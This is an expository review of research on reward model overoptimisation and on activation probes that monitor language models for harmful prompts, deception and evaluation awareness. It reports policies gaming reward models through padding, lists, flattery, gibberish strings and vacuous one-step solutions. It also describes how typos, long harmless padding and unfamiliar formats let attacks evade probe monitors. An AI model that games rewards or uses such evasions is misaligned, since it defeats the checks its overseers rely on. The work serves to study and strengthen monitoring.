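More preference data should leave fewer errors to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculate how much it can help. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to a given prompt. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no method can improve average quality by more than

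σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

When K is the smaller term, the limit grows with the square root of the KL divergence, like the early part of the earlier curves. The other term reflects how little can be learned from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, and the best of m normal draws is about σ·√(2 ln m) above average. Once K exceeds this term, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may lead to overoptimisation.

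Because of the logarithm, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful budget by at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. In best-of-n selection, an increase of 2.3 nats allows about ten times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. The answers in their theoretical model share no features, so the limit on how far optimisation helps comes entirely from missing information. The close fit suggests the amount of data may largely determine this limit, whatever kind of error appears beyond that point.

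Developers can also collect new comparisons between the trained policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and optimise again. Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting a distance d into k such rounds would add β·d·ln k to the final reward, so each extra round would help less than the one before. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried four rounds with a gold model in place of human judges. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero after about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation always remained.

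Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was also safer than continuing from the previous round, because a badly overoptimised policy rarely recovered.

Even reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons did much better than the first, with no more data. They might not have improved if every reward model had only its own accidental flaws, because retraining could then have replaced one set with another. Comparisons between the kinds of answer that optimisation produces evidently help. They could correct a misleading pattern in the original data or remove accidental errors in a region that data didn't cover, so the results don't settle where the errors come from.

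### Length, lists and flattery

Some reward model errors are easy to recognise. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features that preference models may reward too much: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite the answers to exaggerate that feature while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges with the majority choice of three people.

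The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and the reward models did so more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. People judged the exaggerated versions slightly worse (the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but a reward model tended to prefer them (+0.36).

The training data help explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The correlation among those pairs is 0.31, enough to make list formatting a useful feature. For jargon, the share was 54.4%. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected.

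We can apply the 2019 definitions here by letting the perturbation set contain every rewrite that people judge no better than the original answer, including padding. A policy can pad a bad answer as easily as a good one, which destroys the correlation between length and quality, so length is a non-robust feature. Jargon is non-robust for the same reason.

Flattery is probably another example. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, so flattery had little effect on their judgement of quality, but the language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The experiment gives less direct evidence that flattery predicts people's choices in ordinary preference data, although Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favoured it.

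Lists are a harder case because people preferred them too. The reward models strongly preferred lists but disagreed with people only about 15% of the time. The reward model has made no error if people would still want the lists after reflection, but if they chose them because lists look thorough, the error is in the labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect errors in the labels, since it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

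Bharadwaj and colleagues also added training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was labelled "worse" and trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The data therefore contribute to these biases, much as they contributed to the fragility of image classifiers. Unlike the patterns in those images, length and flattery are visible to people, who can measure them and write counterexamples, but this method only works for biases that somebody has noticed.

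### Errors that survive averaging

If an error belongs to one reward model, the average score of several models should be less affected by it. Suppose that model m gives an answer the score

true quality + b + e_m

where b is an error that every model shares and e_m is an independent error of model m alone. Averaging M models divides the variance of the independent part by M but leaves b unchanged. If each part has a variance of 0.5, a single model has a total error variance of 1. An average of five models has 0.6, and an average of 100 models still has 0.505. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies: as the group of reward models grows, the optimised policy approaches the one that suits their average reward, including any bias they share.

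Eisenstein and colleagues tested such groups, called ensembles, on real preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons; their accuracy had a standard deviation below one percentage point on both preference tasks.

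Optimisation revealed large differences between the reward models. When one model picked the best of several answers, the others gave that answer a lower score than the first model had. This is close to the transfer test used for images. Models that shared the first model's pretrained weights gave its choice higher scores than models from other pretraining runs did, so part of the undeserved score came from chance differences in pretraining. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time.

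Ensembles helped, especially when their members had different pretraining. On a Reddit summarisation task, best-of-n selection with a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble whose members came from five runs. The errors that averaging removed were model-specific flaws, by the definitions used for images.

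Other errors remained even with the more varied ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five changes that reinforcement learning still produced. Summaries optimised for quality became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Summaries optimised for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague statement is less likely to be wrong. In a chat assistant, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%.

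Only about 8% of the preferred answers in this preference data were lists, and the share was about the same for rejected answers. List format was therefore not a useful feature in this dataset, unlike in the one that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, yet the ensemble and three of its five members rewarded it. The members had the same design, learned from the same preference data and saw similar text in pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolated in the same wrong way to answers far from the training data. An error that several reward models share therefore does not necessarily come from a non-robust feature of their preference data.

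Shared errors also affect evaluation. When Eisenstein and colleagues judged the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, they saw less overoptimisation than when they used a separate language model that had never seen those preferences. Measuring disagreement within an ensemble doesn't solve this problem because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, disagreement can reveal the errors of individual judges but not an error they all make.

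Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. Human judges confirmed that the attacks succeeded 100% of the time against one leading reward model and about 80% of the time against two others. Policies trained for too long produced successful attacks only about 20% of the time, and many of their answers were good apart from quirks such as excessive formatting.

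Each reward model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third rewarded missing punctuation. Transfer of the attacks was weak where the first model was involved and absent between the other two. This is weaker evidence for model-specific flaws than it looks, because the search favoured answers on which two models disagreed. As with Nakkiran's images, the method shows that such flaws exist but not how often ordinary optimisation finds them. Reward models retrained to reject these answers were no less accurate on a standard benchmark, which is consistent with model-specific flaws, since learning to ignore a useful pattern would probably have reduced accuracy.

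### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Reward models make their most extreme errors on text that no person would mistake for an answer. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) optimised meaningless strings against two reward models from the same series. The one built on Llama ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The other was built on Qwen. The table shows average scores on 100 prompts for two settings of the search.

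| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Optimised gibberish, first setting | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, second setting | +43.78 | +14.81 |

The Llama-based reward model scored 97.6% of the strings in the first setting and all 800 in the second above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored badly, so the reward models don't simply give high scores to unfamiliar text. The optimised strings must contain something specific that raises the score.

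Zhang and colleagues also shortened the strings from the first setting to see how the Llama-based model's score changed with length. The average score stayed below that of GPT-5's answers at lengths up to 1,792 tokens, then rose from about +7 to more than +30 between 1,792 tokens and the full 2,048. They suggest that the effect depends on length, but a particular ending could be responsible instead, because shortening a string also removes its ending and the search had scored only complete strings. Adding neutral text to a shortened string, or moving its last 256 tokens elsewhere, would help to separate these explanations.

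Zhang and colleagues don't report testing whether a string optimised against one reward model also works against the other. They succeeded against both, but ran a separate search for each. This shows that both models have weaknesses of this kind, but not whether the gibberish exploits flaws specific to one model or something reward models have in common. The sudden drop in score when the strings are shortened is weak evidence of a flaw specific to one model, since errors that involve features tend to survive small changes better.

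A transfer test would take little work, because it only requires scoring the existing strings with other reward models. If the strings failed on those models, an ensemble of varied models would probably reject them. If they succeeded on reward models from other developers, with different preference data and pretraining, averaging the models' scores would give little protection. Success on models from the same series would be weaker evidence that the strings transfer widely, because those models may have learned from much the same preference comparisons.

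Even successful transfer would not make the strings non-robust features in the 2019 sense. Patterns of this kind hardly ever occur in preference data, so they can't have predicted people's choices there, unless they contain hard-to-recognise fragments of patterns that did. A learnability test could check whether they contain such fragments. Researchers would pair gibberish optimised for a high score with gibberish optimised for a low one, label the first as preferred, and train a new reward model on these pairs from different starting weights. If the new model predicted people's choices between ordinary answers, the gibberish would have to contain patterns that help predict those choices. Both texts in each pair need to be gibberish, since otherwise the new model could just learn to prefer gibberish to prose.

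The strings are also a poor guide to normal training, because Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty. If a policy's starting model gave each token of one of these 2,048-token strings a probability of one in a thousand, learning to write that string every time would require a KL divergence of about 14,000 nats from the starting model. The policies that Wolf and colleagues trained went wrong at about 200 nats. A policy under ordinary limits would be much more likely to learn padding, lists or flattery first.

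### Reward models that score each step

A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, such as a worked solution to a maths problem, rather than only the final answer. Developers hope this will reward sound reasoning and show which step went wrong. In maths, researchers can also check the final answer exactly, so they don't need a gold model to detect overoptimisation.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, using only the score from a process reward model. With a Skywork reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With a Qwen one, the score reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero.

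The two policies failed in different ways. The Skywork reward model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, and its policy learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning. The Qwen reward model checks for the first mistake and scores a solution by its worst step. Its policy learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which received full marks because it contained no mistake.

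Tiwari and colleagues then reworded the Skywork policy's solutions without altering the mathematics. Before training, solutions to new problems scored 0.246 on average. Training raised this to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. Rewording ordinary solutions lowered the scores given by a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that training had produced wording that scored especially well. The remaining 57% of the gain survived rewording, but the solutions' accuracy was so low that little of that gain can reflect correct reasoning. Some of the reward model's errors evidently involve patterns larger than the choice of words, such as the overall shape of a thorough solution.

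Both reward models missed serious faults even without optimisation. Removing the question lowered the average score by 0.20 for the larger Skywork model and by only 0.07 for Qwen. Inserting a false assumption lowered it by 0.15 for Skywork and 0.78 for Qwen. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining the two models because their weaknesses are so different.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of 100 tokens that raise the scores of faulty solutions. A string optimised on eight solutions from 2024 raised the smallest Skywork model's average score from 0.305 to 0.924 on eight solutions to new problems. A separate search against the larger Skywork model raised scores by only 0.06, and one against Qwen did not raise them at all. The first string transferred between problems within one reward model, which is little evidence about whether other models share the weakness. They do not report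 trying a string made for one reward model on another.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause by comparing two process reward models with the same design and data, one trained with step labels and the other without. Policies exploited both, but they took much longer to exploit the model trained without step labels and did so in a different way. A network's errors can depend on its training objective as well as its data, as Li and colleagues found for images.

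Rewarding steps can also make results worse when the steps are useful. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a system learned to edit video with a process reward for steps such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the reward for the finished result fell. The system kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing anything. Inspecting footage, like writing a longer answer, is useful only up to a point, and training had pushed the system past it. When the researchers reduced the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30, the average result on the first three types of task was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from rewarding only the outcome.

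## What activation probes read and why they miss

Reward models mostly go wrong when training searches for high scores, but an activation probe can miss an attack even without such a search. A mistyped word or a format missing from the probe's training data can be enough. This happens partly because a probe learns from a model's activations but not from what the model does with them.

### How a linear probe learns its direction

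To train a probe, developers collect prompts with known labels, such as ℓ = 1 for harmful and ℓ = 0 for harmless, and run each one through the language model. For each prompt i they keep one vector x_i, which may be the activation at the last token or an average over all the tokens. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The probe turns the vector into an estimated probability of harm,

p_i = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(w·x_i + b) ) )

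and training adjusts w and b until these estimates fit the labels. At each step, the adjustment to w is proportional to

Σ (ℓ_i − p_i) · x_i

so the prompts that the probe gets most wrong have the most influence. The sum contains only labels, estimates and activations. The model's reply appears nowhere in it, so a probe can use any direction that separates the two classes, including one that the model's later layers ignore.

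Some probes use the average activation of one class minus that of the other as w, without this training, as Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) describe in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction the same way.

A small example shows how the wrong direction can win. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one that tracks harm and one that tracks the layout of the prompt. In the training data, both average +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The harm number has a standard deviation of 1 and the layout number has a standard deviation of 0.2, because each class comes from sources with a consistent layout. If the numbers are independent and normally distributed within each class, and the classes are equally common, the best linear score is

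2 · harm + 50 · layout

On new prompts from the same sources, this probe makes almost no mistakes, while a probe that used harm alone would be right 84% of the time. But a typical harmful prompt in the harmless layout scores 2 − 50 = −48, so the probe classifies it as safe with near certainty.

### What a probe reads and what the model uses

An image classifier's answer is the behaviour that matters, so if changing a picture alters the answer, the classifier was using whatever changed. A probe is a classifier that developers attach to another model, so a feature can affect the probe's answer without affecting the model's behaviour, or the reverse. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model depends on it.

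Networks often encode information they don't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a linguistic property from a network's activations well above chance even when the property was random noise. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read three variables from small models trained on nested brackets, but removing the directions for two of them barely affected the models' performance on the task.

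In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features a truthfulness probe reads in Gemma 2 9B with those that influence the model's answers. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They then ranked the features by how closely each aligns with the probe's weights and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer is to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

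Removing features that ranked high for both the probe and the model flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had a larger effect on the probe's score. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference was smaller, and removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers while removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The probe and the model evidently share some features, but we can't tell which ones from the probe's weights alone.

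Probes on image networks have the same problem. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from tokens that no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from tokens that did influence it. The mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses therefore comes from probing itself, not from working with text. This means a change to a prompt can move a monitoring probe's score without changing how the model interprets the request.

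### How much a typo changes an activation

Typing errors are a common change of this kind. By one estimate, over 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical errors. In *Latent Undertow*, a workshop paper that cites this estimate, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) of the security company Zenity replaced letters in 100 ordinary prompts with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. They compared the activations with and without the typo in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

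At the mistyped token, the activation kept about the same length but rotated by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer. For comparison, the activations at the end of two unrelated prompts differed by 34.6° in Llama's last layer. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A typo ten tokens before the end of a message rotated the final activation by only 4.7°. Replacing the question mark at the end with a full stop rotated that activation by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash rotated the activation by 26.4°.

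Simple geometry limits what such a rotation can do to a linear probe. Let an activation of length R rotate by an angle θ without changing length. The old and new activations form two equal sides of a triangle, and the third side, which is the change between them, has length 2R·sin(θ/2). If the probe's weight vector has length 1, its score cannot change by more than that:

|change in score| ≤ 2R · sin(θ/2)

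| Rotation | Largest possible change in score |
|---|---|
| 4.7° | 0.08R |
| 10° | 0.17R |
| 26.4° | 0.46R |
| 45° | 0.77R |

If an attack scores 0.2R above the alarm threshold, no rotation of 10° can hide it, but a rotation of 45° might.

The score changes by the full amount only when the activation moves along the probe's direction, w. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a move in a random direction would typically have only about 1/64 of its length along w. A 45° rotation in a random direction would therefore change the score by about 0.012R. A typo changes the score a lot only when it shifts the activation partly along w. The measured scores, which run from 0 to 1, are consistent with this. Typing errors hardly changed the score of the median malicious prompt, but one malicious prompt in 20 lost 0.49 or more.

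### Missed attacks behind a high AUC

David and colleagues tested the consequences with a linear probe on the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on clean text to recognise malicious prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The data were 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. The researchers then added up to five small slips near the end of each test message, such as a mistyped word, a misplaced capital or a missing full stop, changing 3.3 characters on average.

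These slips belong in the perturbation set with other typos. According to a language model judge, the three models still understood the request in 96% to 100% of the cases it checked.

| | Clean messages | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected at 1% false alarms | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Attacks detected at 5% false alarms | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| AUC | 0.9980 | 0.9925 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probe missed 14.6% of attacks instead of 2.6%, even though its AUC barely changed.

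The two results are compatible because AUC is the average detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A monitor allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless prompts uses only the first hundredth of that range. If detection fell by 12 percentage points throughout that hundredth and nowhere else, AUC would fall by 0.0012. Most of the average comes from false-alarm rates too high for developers to accept, where almost any probe catches nearly every attack.

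Choosing a new threshold does not recover the loss, since some attacks now score below harmless prompts that the old threshold already let through. A more flexible classifier doesn't help either. A small neural network that read the same token lost 12.5 points. What mattered was which tokens the probe read, as this table of changes in detection at 1% false alarms shows:

| What the probe reads | Slips near the end | Typo in every second word |
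|---|---|---|
| Last token, linear | −12.0 points | −6.9 points |
| Average of the last 16 tokens, linear | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, plain average after a small network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned importance | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, keeping only the highest scores | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Averaging activations over the whole message protects against a few errors in one place but not against errors throughout it, because most of the activations being averaged are then disturbed.

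David and colleagues also tried two remedies that keep the linear probe. Training it on prompts with random typing errors raised detection on the damaged messages from 85.4% to 93.8%. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message, and reading the activation at the end of that text, raised it to 98.7%. The added text helps because the effect of a typo has mostly faded by the point where the probe reads the activation. The system discards this text before the model replies.

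### When a whole dataset is new

All of these test prompts came from the same 29 datasets as the training prompts. David and colleagues also left out each dataset in turn, trained probes on the others, and tested them on the one left out. On prompts without typing errors, AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. These are averages over the seven datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts. On the same seven, the linear probe caught only 38.9% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate.

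Performance varied widely around these averages. With a fixed threshold, the linear probe correctly classified 97.5% of the prompts in one new dataset and 21.7% in another. All five types of probe wrongly flagged more than 97% of the harmless prompts in a collection of conversations about using software tools. Switching to a new dataset reduced performance far more than adding a few typos did.

They took this method from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), which applied it to 18 datasets and four language models. Fomin's probes lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points of AUC when the test dataset was new. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. One reason may be that many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can get the label right by identifying the dataset. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source dataset from the model's features, and it was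 right 96.6% of the time. This cannot explain the whole drop, because the gap was still 12.5 points on a group of five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

Fomin then looked for the features responsible. Of the 50 that the Llama probe weighted most heavily, 14 lost at least half their weight, or changed sign, when some dataset was left out of training. These look like shortcuts that identify a dataset. But removing all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features supplied the same information. Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap.

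Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points on average, though accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate an attack, which may be why none of the seven standard corrections that Fomin tried came close to closing the gap.

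### Trigger words and test formats

More controlled experiments show which cues probes use. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same sets, but a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of harmful prompts from other datasets.

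GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these harmless prompts as malicious. For Llama 3.1 8B, they classified only 20.6% of the rewritten prompts from one dataset correctly. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The paraphrase is the clearest test because it changes only the wording, and the correct answer is "harmless" both before and after. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

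Training on a single pair of datasets makes such mistakes likely, so these figures probably overstate the problem for probes with more varied data. But adding artificial examples can introduce new cues. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write extra spam emails for a probe with very few real ones. Doubling the number of examples helped, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probe worse, and they suspect it had started to learn the language model's writing style.

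*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in format. Devbunova rewrote ordinary chat requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and a standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. After training on all four combinations of purpose and format, the probe mislabelled 7.2% of the rewritten requests and correctly labelled every conversational test prompt.

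This is a large improvement, but the second probe's training and test prompts came from the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise each source instead of the difference between testing and ordinary use. Evaluating the probe on prompts from a fifth source would help show which it learned.

### What lie detectors detect

Probes for lying are harder to check because honesty tends to coincide with many other properties, such as being the likely answer and following instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests that separate these properties. In one, the model is told to put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The wrong answer is in square brackets and the right answer is in round ones, so a probe that tracks obedience will rate the wrong answer as more truthful. Other tests made the false answer more likely than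 the true one, or gave the model a character who privately believes something false.

Each of the eight existing probes failed at least one of the three tests. The researchers' own probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included answers that conflicted with an instruction. Since all the probes were linear and differed mainly in their training data, this is good evidence that the data caused many of the failures.

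Some probes are trained on a model's activations when it has instructions either to be honest or to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested such probes on inserted replies that made no claim and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished between the two instructions. They can therefore score well by detecting the instruction, which would not help if a model lied without being told to.

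Probes give mixed results on reworded text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction for honesty had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that a probe for correct answers kept an AUC of 0.926 on new questions with reworded answers, but its rewording was much milder and only added fixed phrases such as "Simply put" before the answer.

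A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUC on three new datasets was 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95 using only each activation's position along the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most.

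Yoo and Skapars next searched for the directions that would have worked. A probe that used about 13 of these directions, and was trained only on role-play, reached an AUC of 0.93 on the dataset where the original had scored 0.71. The search used labels from the new dataset, so a developer could not repeat it for an unknown threat. But when a language model picked 19 directions by reading examples from the role-play data alone, AUC on that dataset still rose to 0.88. On the hardest dataset it rose only from 0.61 to 0.66. The original probe had mostly relied on other directions, which separated the role-play examples well but transferred badly.

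### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt can run to about a million tokens, but training on prompts that long is expensive, so they trained most of their probes on short ones. They then tested the probes on harmful requests placed before, after or between large amounts of harmless code.

A probe that averages its score over all the tokens missed nearly every attack. If each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −0.1, the average is 2.45 in a prompt of 100 tokens but −0.0997 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, almost the same as the −0.1 that harmless code alone would score.

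An attention probe uses a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. With y_j as the activation of token j after a small network has processed it, each part of the probe, called a head, computes

Σ exp(q·y_j) · (v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

where q learns which tokens are important and v learns what they indicate. This probe did little better on long prompts, presumably because hundreds of thousands of small weights still add up. A design called MultiMax keeps only the highest value of v·y_j for each head, so harmless text cannot dilute it. But every extra token is another chance of a high score by accident. If one harmless token in a million crossed the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise an alarm 59% of the time.

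Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
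| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute. An automated search of about 2,500 designs found similar solutions based on the highest values.

Multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages, remained difficult for every probe. The training data contained only 41 of them, compared with 1,928 short attacks, so more examples might help.

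Kramár and colleagues also paired their selected probe with a language model that classifies prompts. They used the probe's classification when its score was very low or very high, and the language model's classification otherwise. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. They report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

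### Fragile features or unfamiliar data

The non-robust features found in 2019 still predicted the label on separately collected pictures, and only an attack reversed them. Under ordinary distribution shift, a feature stops predicting the label when the data come from a different source, even if nobody has changed an input.

Most of the drop in probe performance on new datasets looks like distribution shift. A benchmark's layout predicts the label only because of how the benchmark was assembled, and it probably reveals little about prompts elsewhere. The same is true of the multiple-choice format in Devbunova's experiment. Balanced training data helped there, but it should help with either kind of failure, so its success doesn't show which one occurred.

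Trigger words fit the 2019 account better. Words such as "bomb" and "kill" probably do appear more often in harmful requests everywhere, and rewording can remove them, just as a cipher can hide plainly worded signs of harm from a chat model.

The last token's activation also fits the definition of a non-robust feature, since it predicts malicious intent well until a harmless typing error disturbs it. David and colleagues added errors by a fixed recipe and did not search for the worst ones, so the feature may be more fragile than they measured. But non-robustness explains less here than it does for images. Reading the activation 30 tokens later removed nearly all of the loss in performance, which suggests that the weakness lies mainly in where the probe reads and not in a misleading pattern in the data. Similarly, on long prompts, an average over tokens is non-robust by definition because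 harmless code can change it without changing the right answer, but the probe fails simply because the added tokens dilute the average, and combining the scores differently mostly fixes this.

Some errors may also be specific to one model. When Fomin left a dataset of prompt injections aimed at software agents out of training, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 98.9% of them and the probe on a small Qwen model detected none. A learnability test could show how common such errors are. Researchers would reword prompts until a probe gives the wrong answer, label them with that answer, and train a new probe on them using another model's activations. If the new probe did well on unaltered prompts from datasets that neither probe had seen, the rewording must have changed something that predicts malicious intent more generally.

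## What makes learned classifiers harder to fool

The 2019 account implies that different errors need different fixes. More data of the same kind will not stop a classifier from relying on a fragile pattern that predicts the label, so someone has to decide which changes to the input should not matter and train the classifier to ignore them. An error specific to one set of weights should be easier to remove, by averaging several models or smoothing a single one.

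Earlier results fit the second half of this. Averaging reward models removed some errors but not the shared ones, and sharpness-aware minimisation removed many flaws from image classifiers but left their shared features fragile. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and Nishimori, 2026) applies a similar idea to a single reward model. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if it scores better than expected and less likely if it scores worse, so a reward model error that turns "worse" into "better" reinforces a bad answer. The method calculates the smallest change to the reward model's weights that would reverse this judgement, and gives less influence to answers for which a tiny change is enough. In most of the paper's comparisons, policies trained this way won more often than those trained with other methods. But the method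 doesn't correct a bias that survives small changes to the weights, as a strong bias toward long answers probably would.

### Where a robust classifier's gradient points

The 2019 paper's idealised case, with its two clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, also shows what adversarial training does to fragile features. If both clouds have the covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier reports the sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ, so its gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest, is Σ⁻¹μ. Adversarial training leaves μ alone but replaces Σ with

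Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ + ¼Σ² )

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget.

Take the same standard deviations as before, 10 along one axis and 0.1 along the other, with μ = (10, 0.1). Each axis then predicts the label equally well. The formula gives these results:

| 1/λ | Angle between the gradient and the line joining the classes | Push that changes the answer at a class centre | Accuracy with no attack |
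|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 89° | 0.2 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 42° | 7.4 | 84.4% |
| 10 | 6° | 9.9 | 84.2% |

The class centres are 20 units apart. An attacker who follows the ordinary classifier's gradient moves almost at right angles to the direction of the other class and changes the answer after 0.2 units. Against the most robust classifier, the attacker must move nearly halfway to the other class, where a change of answer is reasonable. This classifier is less accurate because it barely uses the narrow axis.

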